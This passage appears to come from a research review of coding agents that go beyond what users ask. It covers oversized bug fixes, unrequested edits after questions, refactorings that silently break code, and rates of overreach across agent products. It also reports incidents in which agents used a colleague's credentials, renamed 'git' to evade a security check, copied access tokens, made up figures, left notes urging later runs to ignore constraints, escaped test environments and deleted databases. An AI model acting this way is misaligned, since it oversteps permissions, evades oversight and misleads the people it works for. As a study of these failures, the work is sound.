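Over all 50 combinations of model and setting, the clause lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of functions repaired by 2.3 percentage points. So asking for smaller edits did not reduce correctness here, and much of the excess was evidently avoidable. Firmer wording reduced the excess further. When the researchers gave Qwen3-14B, a small open model, a three-line budget, its excess fell from 0.123 to 0.024 with almost no change in how many functions it repaired.

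The plain request is not quite neutral, because a model told to "complete" a function has some reason to think that parts are missing. A user who worded the request that way might well accept an added check. But both versions use the word "complete", so it can't explain the effect of the clause.

To see what the excess consisted of, Zhu and colleagues examined the 530 most oversized repairs by five models, those with an excess of at least 0.5. They made up about 6% of the 8,195 repairs that passed. GPT-5.5 labelled each of the 530 and could give a repair several labels.

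| Pattern | Share of the 530 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalisation | 64.2% | one guard needed fixing, and the model added parsing and error handling for several other kinds of input |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | the model replaced a simple count with its own dictionaries and loops |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | a function that wrote one record per line now writes a single array at the end |
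| Feature accretion | 23.6% | a plot gained average lines, a legend and a grid |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | the model added a built-in word list in case the usual one was missing |

Defensive generalisation and feature accretion fit the definition of an unrequested improvement well, because robustness and polish are recognisable standards of quality. Data-flow rewrites are harder to classify, because the model may have compared the two structures and chosen its own, or it may have solved the problem from scratch without evaluating the old structure. Contract drift is probably the most dangerous, because it changes what other code receives while the function's own tests still pass.

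These shares describe extreme cases. About a third of all passing repairs had no excess. The labels also come from a model. When five different models labelled a sample of 500 repairs, they agreed well on most patterns but only moderately on contract drift. A person who checked 100 oversized repairs found unnecessary edits in 79 and valid alternative fixes in 17, and could not decide about the other four.

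The amount of unnecessary change also depended on the type of bug. Errors in list positions and slices led to some of the largest rewrites, even though models usually fixed them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a one-token error can look like a deeper problem, such as a missing input check, and that the model then treats the rest of the function as suspect.

In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different measure. They planted up to four single-line bugs in each program, which gave 5,751 test cases, and told nine models to make minimal edits. They calculated edit precision, the share of changed lines that the repair required, with a small allowance for fixes slightly longer than the shortest one. If a model changes ten lines and the repair required only one of them, its precision is 10%.

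| Model | Edit precision | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 78% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 66% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 40% | 76% |

DeepSeek would rank first by tests passed, but more than half of the lines it changed were unnecessary. The figures make the models look somewhat worse than they would on the full set of cases, because Chai and colleagues had removed those that nearly all the models handled perfectly. Precision was even lower without the instruction to make minimal edits, falling by 40 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to below 20% for GPT-5.1-Codex.

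Agents did no better on this measure. Models that could see the tests and error messages and try up to three times repaired more programs, but their precision stayed the same or fell. Claude Code, a full coding agent, had the highest precision of the agents, at about 50%. According to Chai and colleagues, models mostly responded to a failed test with another broad rewrite instead of using it to locate the bug.

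They also inspected a sample of patches by hand. Among failed patches that contained some correct edits, 39% had repaired every planted bug and then broken something else. Edits outside the known repair are usually unnecessary, but in about 2% of the patches that passed with excess edits, precision was low because the model had fixed a real bug in the original solution that the researchers had not known about.

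### Why the studies seem to disagree

When fixing planted bugs, models often change several times as much code as the repair requires, but agents working on whole tasks in real repositories leave about as much unneeded code as developers do.

Much of the difference comes from how finely each study divides a patch. As in the timeout example, undoing a whole block can't separate a fix from the excess around it. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's 60-line repair of an off-by-one error counts as excess when compared with the smallest repair. But if the same rewrite formed one block in a repository patch, all 60 lines would count as needed. Many patches have only one block. When Goel and colleagues looked only at patches with at least two code blocks, the needed share fell to about 0.75 for agents and 0.73 for developers.

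The studies also use different baselines. Zhu and colleagues and Chai and colleagues compare models' changes with the smallest possible repair, but neither group measured how much more a human developer would change when repairing the same functions. Goel and colleagues use human patches, which are a more forgiving baseline because developers also write code that no test requires.

Differences in the tasks and models matter too. A real issue often needs changes in several places, but when a one-token change is enough, almost anything else a model does is excess. None of the models in Zhu and colleagues' main results is among the 18 in the repository study, most of which are newer. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be real progress, but the studies can't show how much because the method changed too.

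The size of the codebase seems to matter less. Chai and colleagues built a second, smaller set with longer bugs, nearly half of them in files from real repositories. GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 84% of this set with a precision of 61%, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76% with a precision of 78%. When edits are compared line by line with a known repair, over-editing appears in large files as well as small ones.

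### Patches that pass but would not be merged

Tests and smallest repairs are both substitutes for the judgement of the people who maintain the code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sought that judgement directly in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by agents as if deciding whether to merge them into the project's main version, and 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers were not told which patches came from people.

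The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR adjusted for this by dividing the agents' results by 68%, so a 34% acceptance rate would count as 50%. Even after the adjustment, about half of the agent patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection from three categories that METR offered. "Core functionality" meant that the patch did not solve the issue or contained bugs. "Breaks other code" meant that it touched unrelated code and damaged it. "Code quality" covered verbose code and departures from the project's standards. Unrequested improvements could fall under either of the last two, but a badly written patch may contain nothing extra. According to the technology news site The Decoder, many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The figure of one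 half is therefore better evidence that the tests miss a good deal that maintainers care about, and it does not estimate how often agents over-edit. Those gaps in the tests weaken any measure that relies on them to decide what was needed.

The models' patches also failed for different reasons. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models, and most of the progress from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality. All five models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may have different rates. METR also notes that the agents had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after the first round of comments.

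### Proofreading that becomes rewriting

Prose has no tests to rerun, but researchers who work on grammar correction distinguish correcting a text from improving it. A "minimal-edit" correction repairs clear errors and otherwise leaves the wording alone, while a "fluency" correction also makes the text sound better. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) notes that the standard minimal-edit benchmarks treat a wrong change as worse than a missed error. A needless correction may lead a learner to believe that a good sentence was faulty.

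In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) tested seven models on sentences from English essays, most of them by learners. The plain request was to fix all grammar and spelling errors and to copy the sentence if it had none. Often, less than 45% of a model's edits matched corrections by human annotators. Some of the other edits may have been reasonable alternatives, but many replaced correct words with synonyms or polished the style.

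Instructing the models to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase raised the overall score for six of the seven, but it also made them miss more of the real errors. Recall, the share of the annotators' corrections that a model made, fell by 6 to 22 points. Zhu and colleagues did not find this drawback in code. It probably arises because errors are hard to distinguish from awkward phrases, so a model that leaves awkward phrases alone will also leave some errors. A planted bug doesn't have this ambiguity, and a test shows whether it is gone.

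Karpo and Chernodub also found that models edited less when they received many sentences at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences unchanged when given one per request and 51% when given 120. The researchers suspect that a model with more text to process gives less attention to optional changes, but they did not test this.

Such edits can change the meaning of whole essays. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how students and three models revised the same 86 essays about self-driving cars, which the students had written in 2021, in response to the same comments from a human expert. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models increased the number of adjectives by 40 to 87% and cut pronouns by 31 to 56%. The students' revisions typically changed the number of words in each class by less than 5%.

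In one case, Claude Haiku had instructions to correct only the grammar, but it changed the student's "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the argument. In some comments, the expert asked for better claims or evidence, and a model could have read those as permission to do more, which complicates the comparison a little. But the students worked from the same comments and changed far less.

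Agents can damage a document through errors as well as through attempts to improve it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, and even the best had corrupted about 25% of a document's content after 20 rounds of edits. Most of the harm came from sparse but severe errors in the requested work. Unlike smoothing a sentence, changing a number in a table by mistake doesn't improve the document by any standard.

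Models often over-correct most when a text has few errors. *CLFEC* (2026), a study of error correction in professional Chinese writing, found that models' precision rose with the number of errors in a passage, and that a larger share of their edits to cleaner text were needless changes of style. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (2026) describes the same problem in old newspapers and books that libraries have scanned and converted to text, where models tend to over-correct passages that already have almost no conversion errors. A request to correct a text implies that it contains errors, and a model that finds few real ones may change something else instead.

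## When agents act without being asked to

Studies of excess edits cover cases where the user asked for a change. But an agent can also edit a program when the user only asked a question about it, or take an extra step, such as deleting a file, that the request can't reasonably be read to include. Comparing the agent's work with the smallest sufficient change doesn't help much in these cases, because no change may have been needed. Researchers instead look for actions the user didn't authorize, both in staged sessions and in records of real ones.

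### Questions treated as orders

Lim and Neo measured how often coding agents change files when a programmer asks only for an explanation, such as "why is this slow?" Capable models increasingly recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them, so the researchers built their test on real sessions. They took these from the public dataset in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), for which programmers agreed to log their work with coding agents.

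Lim and Neo selected 100 sessions from 41 projects and cut each one off just after the agent had finished a turn. A language model then played the user for up to three more exchanges, imitating the real user's tone, and made up the output of any command the agent ran. In one scenario, the simulated user asked only "how" or "why" questions and never requested a change. The agent could read any file. The same language model then judged whether the agent had also edited, created or deleted any files.

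Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Each model attempted each session only once, but the gap between 31 and 6 is too large to attribute to chance.

In Kimi K3's most overeager session, the user asked why the agent had chosen a silent fallback instead of stopping the run, and whether this would create a duplicate task. The agent agreed with both criticisms, edited three files and added a further change the user had never requested. When asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek V4 Pro built it, then reported that it was "fully feasible" and already in place.

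Such edits can meet all three conditions for an unrequested improvement. The question permits an answer, the answer doesn't need an edit, and the edit repairs or extends the program. But people also use questions as polite requests, and a user who points out a likely bug may well hope that the agent will fix it. In one session, a user asked Kimi K3 for a better way to handle some software builds. The model reasoned that the message was a question but "might be inviting a solution", thought at length about possible designs, and then edited the file.

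This defence has some weight because Lim and Neo used only sessions in which the agent had written all the code, so the users probably relied on it for every change. A programmer who writes most of the code would have less reason to mean "fix this" when asking "why does this happen?" Even so, an agent that can't tell which the user meant could answer the question and offer to fix the problem.

The count also depends on whether immaterial edits are included. A person reviewed ten of the sessions without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it on seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments, text documents or a file of background notes for agents. The judge counted these edits because its instructions covered any file, while the reviewer considered them immaterial. After weighting the sample to match the full set, Lim and Neo put the judge's precision at 55%, meaning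 that the reviewer would have accepted about half of the sessions the judge flagged. Ten sessions are too few for that figure to be reliable, but the rates of 31, 15 and 6 do include some edits that could not affect how a program runs.

Those edits are usually still outside the request. The notes file is a less clear case, because some projects expect agents to keep one up to date as part of the job.

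The continuations seem to have been realistic. When another judge compared continued and original sessions with a separate set of real ones, it picked the continued session as more realistic 42% of the time and the original session 43% of the time. Lim and Neo also found no case where a model said outright that it was in a test. However, the original sessions all came from Claude Code and none of the three models is a Claude model, so each had to continue work that a different model had started.

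### Traps on harmless tasks

Qu and colleagues tested a wider range of unsanctioned actions. They ran four agent products on 500 harmless tasks, for a total of about 7,500 runs. They counted a run as overeager if the agent set off at least one of the traps described earlier, such as deleting the only copy of some credentials. The rate of overeager runs averaged 10.8% across 15 combinations of product and model.

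Only some of these actions count as unrequested improvements. An agent that goes too far in a cleanup, or rewrites settings the user never mentioned, may make the project tidier by some standard. Other common traps involved exposing personal data or bypassing a safety check, which don't improve the project. The 10.8% therefore measures overreach in general, on tasks that the researchers designed to make it possible.

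Stating the permitted scope in the prompt spoils this kind of test, because the agent no longer has to infer the scope. To measure the effect, Qu and colleagues wrote 76 tasks in two versions, identical except that one stated the scope of the user's consent. They ran both versions in Claude Code with three models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager runs, scope stated | Overeager runs, scope not stated |
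|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The effect was much smaller in the wider task set, where Qu and colleagues varied five features of the tasks together, including the style of the prompt, the number of distracting files and how clearly the prompt marked the limits of permission. For GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, the effect of stating the scope fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The researchers describe the larger figure as an upper bound for a sensitive group of tasks. Results on the small set also varied between versions of the tasks. Without the stated scope, MiniMax M2.7 scored 21.1% on one version and 6.6% on another. Stating the scope lowered the rate for all three models, but it is still unclear by how much it would do so on everyday requests.

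The harness made a larger difference. These are the rates for the same three models in all four products on the wider set.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 1.1% of its runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to how each product handles permission. OpenHands tends to stop and ask, while the other three products let more actions go ahead by default. Agents completed 75% of their tasks in OpenHands and 70% in Claude Code, so the low rate in OpenHands did not come from agents doing less. That comparison slightly favours OpenHands, because the researchers excluded its runs that timed out.

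The products also give their models different instructions and tools, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from asking permission. But it does show that a model's overeager rate depends on the harness it runs in. Of the three models, Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate in Claude Code and the lowest in Codex CLI.

The rates may be somewhat too high. Human reviewers checked a sample of 50 runs and found that the automatic rules had caught every overeager run, but that about a quarter of the flagged runs were not overeager. All of these false alarms came from one type of trap, involving files that might change between an agent's check and its action. That type was also among the most frequent in most of the combinations tested.

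### What developers object to in practice

Staged tests show what agents do when they have an opportunity to overreach, but not how often such opportunities arise. The largest study of real sessions, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. A language model found episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass removed any episode that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

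The researchers sorted the episodes into seven categories. An episode could belong to more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit rule from the developer | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request on its own initiative | 10.2% |
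| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% |

The 10.2% comes to about 1,640 episodes, or one for every 12 or 13 sessions. Two patterns recurred. In one, the agent took a narrow task as permission for wider work, such as new infrastructure or changes to the program's architecture. In the other, it treated a question as an instruction, much as in Lim and Neo's experiment. For example, a developer preparing a presentation asked why slide 2 was in landscape format. The agent assumed this was a fault and made the slides narrower. The developer then explained that the whole presentation was supposed to be in widescreen landscape.

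Tang and colleagues probably counted some unrequested improvements under other headings. When a developer had explicitly asked for minimal code and the agent added checks for data that was already valid, they recorded it as a broken rule. They did the same when a developer wanted a small change to let one database column hold empty values and the agent turned it into a full migration procedure. In 39% of the overreach episodes, the agent had also misread what the developer wanted. Those agents may have believed they were doing what the developer asked.

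A more serious limitation is that the study counts only actions that developers complained about. The second pass discarded 13,778 candidate episodes and kept 1,640. About 15% of the discarded episodes, or roughly 2,060, described an unrequested action to which the developer did not visibly object. Some of those developers were presumably pleased with the extra work, while others may not have noticed it or may have undone it without comment. The language model may also have flagged some actions that the developer had wanted. Complaints therefore can't show how often agents took unrequested actions or how many of those actions were unwelcome.

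Developers caught nearly all the problems whose resolution was visible in the logs. Only 1,504 episodes, counting all kinds, had a visible resolution. The agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.5% of these, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself without prompting in 3.0%. These figures somewhat understate self-correction, because an agent that notices its mistake before the developer does may never give the developer anything to object to.

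Developers took over most often after overreach, in 13.3% of the resolved cases. Tang and colleagues suggest that undoing the agent's work is easier than explaining which parts to remove. Most episodes of any kind wasted developers' time and reduced their trust in the agent. About 8% caused easily reversible damage to the code or project, and only 11 episodes in the whole study caused damage that was hard to reverse.

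Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of all such episodes per user message fell. Overreach made up a shrinking share of them, while broken rules and misreported work made up a growing share. The mix of products also changed, but overreach's share still fell when only agents built into code editors were counted. For agents that run from the command line, the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. The records end before the release of several models that developers have since described as overeager.

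### Pushing past a block

Agents also sometimes exceed their authority when something stops them from finishing a task. Lim and Neo tested this by asking an agent to upload a user's changes and open a pull request. The server rejected the user's credentials, but a nearby file contained a colleague's valid ones. The three models used the colleague's account in between 1 and 6 of 100 sessions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often. These rates may understate the tendency, because in some sessions the agent never came across the colleague's credentials.

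In DeepSeek V4 Pro's worst session, the model noted that switching to a colleague's account might be risky, then switched anyway. The simulated user objected that the pull request now appeared under the colleague's name, and asked whether the model could close it or should leave it to the user. The model logged in as the colleague again and closed it.

Using someone else's credentials when the user's own fail is overreach but not an unrequested improvement, and so is removing the protection from a read-only file. One way to distinguish this kind of overreach from an unrequested improvement is to ask whether the agent would have acted without an obstacle. If the user's credentials had worked, the agent would have had no reason to use anyone else's, whereas an agent that tidies a neighbouring function while fixing a bug had no obstacle to get around.

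An agent that rarely makes unrequested edits may still work around a restriction that gets in its way. In Lim and Neo's study, GPT-5.6 Terra changed files least often when asked questions but was, by a small margin, the most likely to work around a protected file.

### What developers disclose

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the announcement of the model, gives the most direct account of agents doing more than users asked. It lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations. When the model meets a minor problem or an ambiguous request during a task, it may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasises long and difficult tasks, and advises users who need an agent to stay within firm limits to state them in the system prompt or a project's instruction file.

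Kimi K3's count of 31 sessions out of 100 is consistent with this account, though Moonshot doesn't say how often the problem occurs. Moonshot's description also covers both kinds of overreach. An agent can respond to an ambiguous request with an improvement nobody wanted, or it can decide to get around a minor problem that is in its way.

Lim and Neo quote examples from other developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Most of these examples involve agents working around obstacles. Anthropic reported rare attempts by Claude Mythos 5 to get around restrictions while pursuing a user's goal. In one, a security check blocked the command `git`, and the model gave the command another name to avoid the check. OpenAI reported that a user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol only to keep a job running. When the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to a remote machine so it could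 restart the job. Both companies found such cases by monitoring their internal use of the models, and outside researchers can't examine that use.

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for publishing cases where its agents misbehave. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes the first six reports. In two, models in training left notes urging their future selves to disregard their normal constraints or to conceal mistakes. In another, agents used an internal software store as a message board. None of the six involved an agent tidying or polishing something without being asked.

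The remaining three cases began with something the agent couldn't do or didn't have. A model looking for earnings figures for a California county used exposed credentials without authorization, still failed to find the figures, and made them up. Another had worked out an answer by running code but had no web source to cite, so it uploaded a file and cited that. In the third case, agents told to use only local files couldn't reach one another's files, so they posted their files on public websites.

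OpenAI disclosed four more incidents in October, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company rated two of them "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

Difficult tasks also contributed to the most serious incidents of the summer, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies put much of the blame on operational mistakes that gave the agents internet access, and on hard or impossible problems that led the agents to cheat. An agent that adds an unwanted safety check to a working function isn't facing a problem of that kind.

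Published incidents are a poor guide to how common each failure is, because companies have little reason to report minor ones, such as a renamed variable. Outside collections have a similar bias. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, 25 of which also involved deception. METR selects for cases in which agents knowingly went too far, so its list would leave out most well-meant tidying.

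Unauthorized deletions are harder to classify. In July 2026, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files, and in some cases whole databases. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, notes that OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. OpenAI confirmed the deletions but called them rare and an "honest mistake", according to a report from The Register in the AI Incident Database.

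An agent might delete a folder because it looks like clutter, because it is in the way of the task, or because the agent ran a command in the wrong location. Only the first is an unrequested improvement. The second is bypassing an obstacle, and the third is an ordinary error. The user loses the same files in each case, so distinguishing the cases requires a record of what the agent was doing just before the deletion.

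## How often refactorings break working code

Users usually notice when an agent deletes a file, but they are less likely to notice a refactoring that changes what a program does for a few inputs, because the code still runs and may look better. The harm from unrequested tidying therefore depends partly on how often refactorings introduce faults and how many of those faults the tests miss.

### What a refactoring has to preserve

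Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta (2026), in *From Human to Machine Refactoring*, quote the standard definition of refactoring, by the programmer Martin Fowler, which requires that a change "does not alter the external behavior of the code". This requirement is called behaviour preservation. If *C* is the original code, *C′* the refactored code and *D* the set of all inputs the code may receive, then

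```
C′ preserves the behaviour of C   if   C′(x) = C(x)   for every x in D
```

To apply this, one has to decide what counts as a result. *FrontierRefactor* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, compares return values, errors, printed output and exit codes, and measures speed separately. Comparing return values could miss the fault in the timeout function. If the server's reply has already arrived, both versions return the same data, and the difference appears only when a caller who passed 0 has to wait.

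One also has to decide which inputs belong in *D*. If no caller could ever pass 0, the shortened line preserves behaviour after all.

The user in that example wanted the default to change, so the agent's line has to match the requested edit, not the original code.

| Caller passes | Timeout after the requested edit | Timeout after the agent's edit | Covered by a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 30 | 30 | yes |
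| 5 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | no |

The last row is enough to show that the refactoring changed the code's behaviour. The first two rows can't show that behaviour was preserved, because they give no information about untested values. Adding tests for 1, 2 and 60 would make the suite look more thorough without exposing the fault.

Sometimes a programmer can settle the matter by reasoning instead, as anyone who knows how `or` treats 0 can do here. Such reasoning can cover all possible values at once, but it is easy in this case only because the line is so short. Wang and colleagues note that no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent.

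### Comparing old and new code on thousands of inputs

Test suites are small partly because someone has to write down the right answer for each input. With a refactoring, the original code can supply the answers. In differential fuzzing, a program called a fuzzer generates many inputs, and a script runs the old and new code on each. Any difference in the results shows the two versions are not equivalent.

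This is still a form of testing, so it can't prove equivalence either. Its success also depends on how the fuzzer picks inputs. If the fuzzer drew the timeout from whole numbers between 0 and 60, it would almost certainly try 0 within 2,000 draws. It would almost certainly miss 0 in the same number of draws if it drew evenly from all 4.3 billion 32-bit integers.

In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used differential fuzzing to test six models. They asked each model to simplify short Python programs and functions, and separately to make them run faster. They also told the models to return the code unchanged if they could not change it safely. Of the 4,368 refactorings produced, 3,538 remained after the researchers removed those that failed to compile or ran out of time. They ran each whole program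 on 1,000 generated inputs and each function on 2,000, and counted a refactoring as a failure if it produced even one mismatch with the original code.

GPT-4o did best, with 18.6% of its refactorings not equivalent to the original code, and Codestral did worst, with 35.1%. About 26% of refactorings failed whether the goal was to simplify the code or to optimise it. These figures exclude the 830 refactorings that the researchers removed, some of which were presumably broken in ways a user would notice immediately.

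The programs came from three standard collections of programming exercises, each with its own tests, so Dristi and Dwyer could count how many of the faulty refactorings would have passed those tests.

| Collection | Tests per problem | Not equivalent | Not equivalent but passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 333 of 1,507 | 69 |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 194 of 766 | 42 |
| APPS | 21.2 | 406 of 1,265 | 91 |
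| Total | | 933 of 3,538 | 202 |

The tests missed between 21% and 22% of the faults in each collection. APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, but its tests missed a similar share. The researchers suspect that many of them run the same paths through the code. The programs in APPS are also more complex, so they may need more tests to reach the same coverage.

Midolo and colleagues, by contrast, checked behaviour with unit tests alone. They found that GPT-4o mini generally preserved the behaviour of 100 Python classes, but their method can't detect silent faults. Whether the refactorings improved the code depended on the measure of quality. Automatic code checkers reported fewer problems afterwards, but a tool designed to predict human judgements rated the code as less readable.

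### How small risks add up

A wrong refactoring that passes every test is the most worrying kind, because nothing prompts the user to look at it again. In Dristi and Dwyer's data, 202 of 3,538 refactorings were of this kind. An agent may make many small refactorings in a patch or a day's work, and each one raises the chance of at least one fault that the tests miss.

```
one refactoring:   202 / 3,538            ≈  5.7%
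ten refactorings:  1 − (1 − 0.057)^10     ≈  44%
```

The second line assumes that the faults are independent. If one misunderstanding causes several faults in the same patch, fewer patches will contain faults, but those that do will contain more. Either way, the expected number of faults is about 0.57 for every ten refactorings.

The risk of a silent fault is somewhat higher among the refactorings that remain after a user discards those that fail a test. If all the equivalent refactorings passed their tests, 2,807 passed in total and 7.2% of those were wrong. A user who accepted ten of them would have a 53% chance of getting at least one silent fault.

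The six models behind these percentages include old ones, such as CodeLlama from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. Each model also had one attempt and couldn't run the code, whereas an agent can normally run the tests and try again. The rate for a current agent is probably lower, but a low rate can still matter when the agent makes many changes. If 1% of refactorings introduce a silent fault, the chance of at least one fault is about 10% after ten refactorings and 63% after a hundred.

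### Results from newer studies

Wang and colleagues asked six recent systems, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to speed up existing code without changing its behaviour. Any difference on a hidden check counted as a failure. Each system attempted each of 60 tasks three times. The top systems preserved behaviour in all three attempts on 65.0% to 73.3% of the tasks.

Half of those tasks required rewriting the code in another language, which is much harder than tidying it. When agents edited the code in place, 86.5% of their attempts preserved its behaviour and about one in seven did not. This is probably the closest available estimate of how often a current agent breaks code in ordinary refactoring, although these agents were trying to make the code faster, not more readable.

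Some of the failures were very small. In one task, an agent's rewrite of Python code for handling network addresses passed 1,564 of 1,567 checks. The rewrite broke some obscure rules about subnet masks, which divide a network into parts. An ordinary test suite might well omit those three checks.

The task was to make the code faster, but of the 774 attempts that preserved behaviour and passed every check, 208 ran slower than the original. One image parser became about thirty times slower. In another attempt, the agent added redundant locking to a write buffer as a precaution, which slowed it by about 5%. A user who received a change like that without asking for it would have a program that still worked correctly but ran slower.

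*SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi et al., 2026) provides newer evidence that even very large test suites miss changes in behaviour. Agents had to move 20 entire projects to a different language, framework, platform or build system. The researchers recorded the original projects' behaviour in 130,118 checks, over 6,000 per project on average. Of 520 attempts, 88 completed the migration and passed every check. The researchers then gave six other coding agents an hour each to find a remaining difference by writing a test that passed on the original project and failed on the new one. These agents succeeded for 60 of the 88.

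Migrating a whole project creates far more opportunities for error than renaming a variable, so the 60 out of 88 figure doesn't carry over to small refactorings. It is still evidence that passing tests can prove little when the change is large. Hong and colleagues also note that an untouched project passes any test that checks for its existing behaviour. An agent that wasn't asked to refactor can always leave the code alone, which carries no risk of breaking anything.

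*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 170 large refactorings that developers had made in real projects, with an average of 11.5 changed files. The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 41.2% of them. An attempt failed if any test failed, and the tests also checked whether the agent had carried out the refactoring, so the 58.8% failure rate does not measure how often the agent broke working code. The most common problem was that agents changed the central files correctly but missed other places that depended on them.

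An unrequested refactoring can still break working code if the agent doesn't finish it. For example, if the agent renames a function but misses one caller, that caller breaks.

*RefactorAssist* (Cordeiro, Noei and Zou, 2026) counted a refactoring as failed if the program did not compile or if any unit test linked to the code failed. It used 10,000 pairs of Java methods and tests. The median first-attempt pass rate ranged from 66.1% for StarCoder2 to 80.8% for GPT-4o. The study tested older models, so it is better evidence of why refactorings fail than of how often they fail today.

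Cordeiro and colleagues examined 300 failures by hand. In 24.3%, the model misunderstood the surrounding code or made something up, and in 15.3% it renamed things inconsistently. In another 13.7%, it added new functionality or variables. The prompt specified a refactoring that kept external behaviour unchanged, so many of these additions look like unrequested improvements.

Most of these failures could be fixed once a test had exposed them. Simple automatic corrections, combined with an agent that read the error messages, raised the share of refactorings that passed from 68.4% to 93.4%. Agents that run tests as they work should therefore leave fewer visible failures than the first-attempt rates suggest, but this process doesn't fix faults that no test detects.

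Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple*, studied whether a refactored file would still fit the project around it. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, produced 1,455 usable refactorings of 150 Java files, and a program compared the text of each file before and after refactoring. The program flagged 93.8% of the refactorings as high risk, but adding or removing five dependencies was enough to trigger that flag. It found signs of at least one broken caller in 7.3% of the refactorings, and changes in constructs such as conditions or error handling in 19.9%.

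None of these figures is a count of confirmed faults, because the program only matched patterns in the text and the researchers did not compile the refactored projects. Only 65 refactorings had conclusive test results, and 60 of those passed, including 50 that the program had flagged as high risk. The models could also change only one file at a time, whereas a real agent that altered a function could have updated its callers in other files.

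The studies' headline figures are therefore not different estimates of one underlying rate.

| Study | Task | What counts as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dristi and Dwyer | simplify or speed up short Python code | any different output on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs | 19–35%, by model |
| Cordeiro and colleagues | refactor Java methods and classes | the code does not compile or fails a linked test | 19–34%, by model |
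| Wang and colleagues | speed up code in place | any difference on a hidden check | 13.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | carry out a large refactoring | any failed test, including for unfinished work | 59%, best model |
| Hong and colleagues | migrate an entire project | an incomplete migration, a failed check or a later counterexample | 95% of attempts |
| Waseem and colleagues | refactor one Java file | textual signs of a broken caller | 7.3% |

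The failure rate rises steeply with the size of the task. An agent is much less likely to break code when it extracts a variable than when it reorganises a project, and a single percentage for "refactoring by AI" would hide that difference.

### Refactorings mixed into other work

In all of these studies, someone asked for the refactoring. Tian and colleagues studied the case closest to unrequested improvement, which is tangled refactoring, or refactoring mixed into a patch meant for another purpose. They took 128 Java issues, checked by hand that none was mainly a request for refactoring, and ran refactoring-detection software on 3,691 agent patches and on the developers' own solutions.

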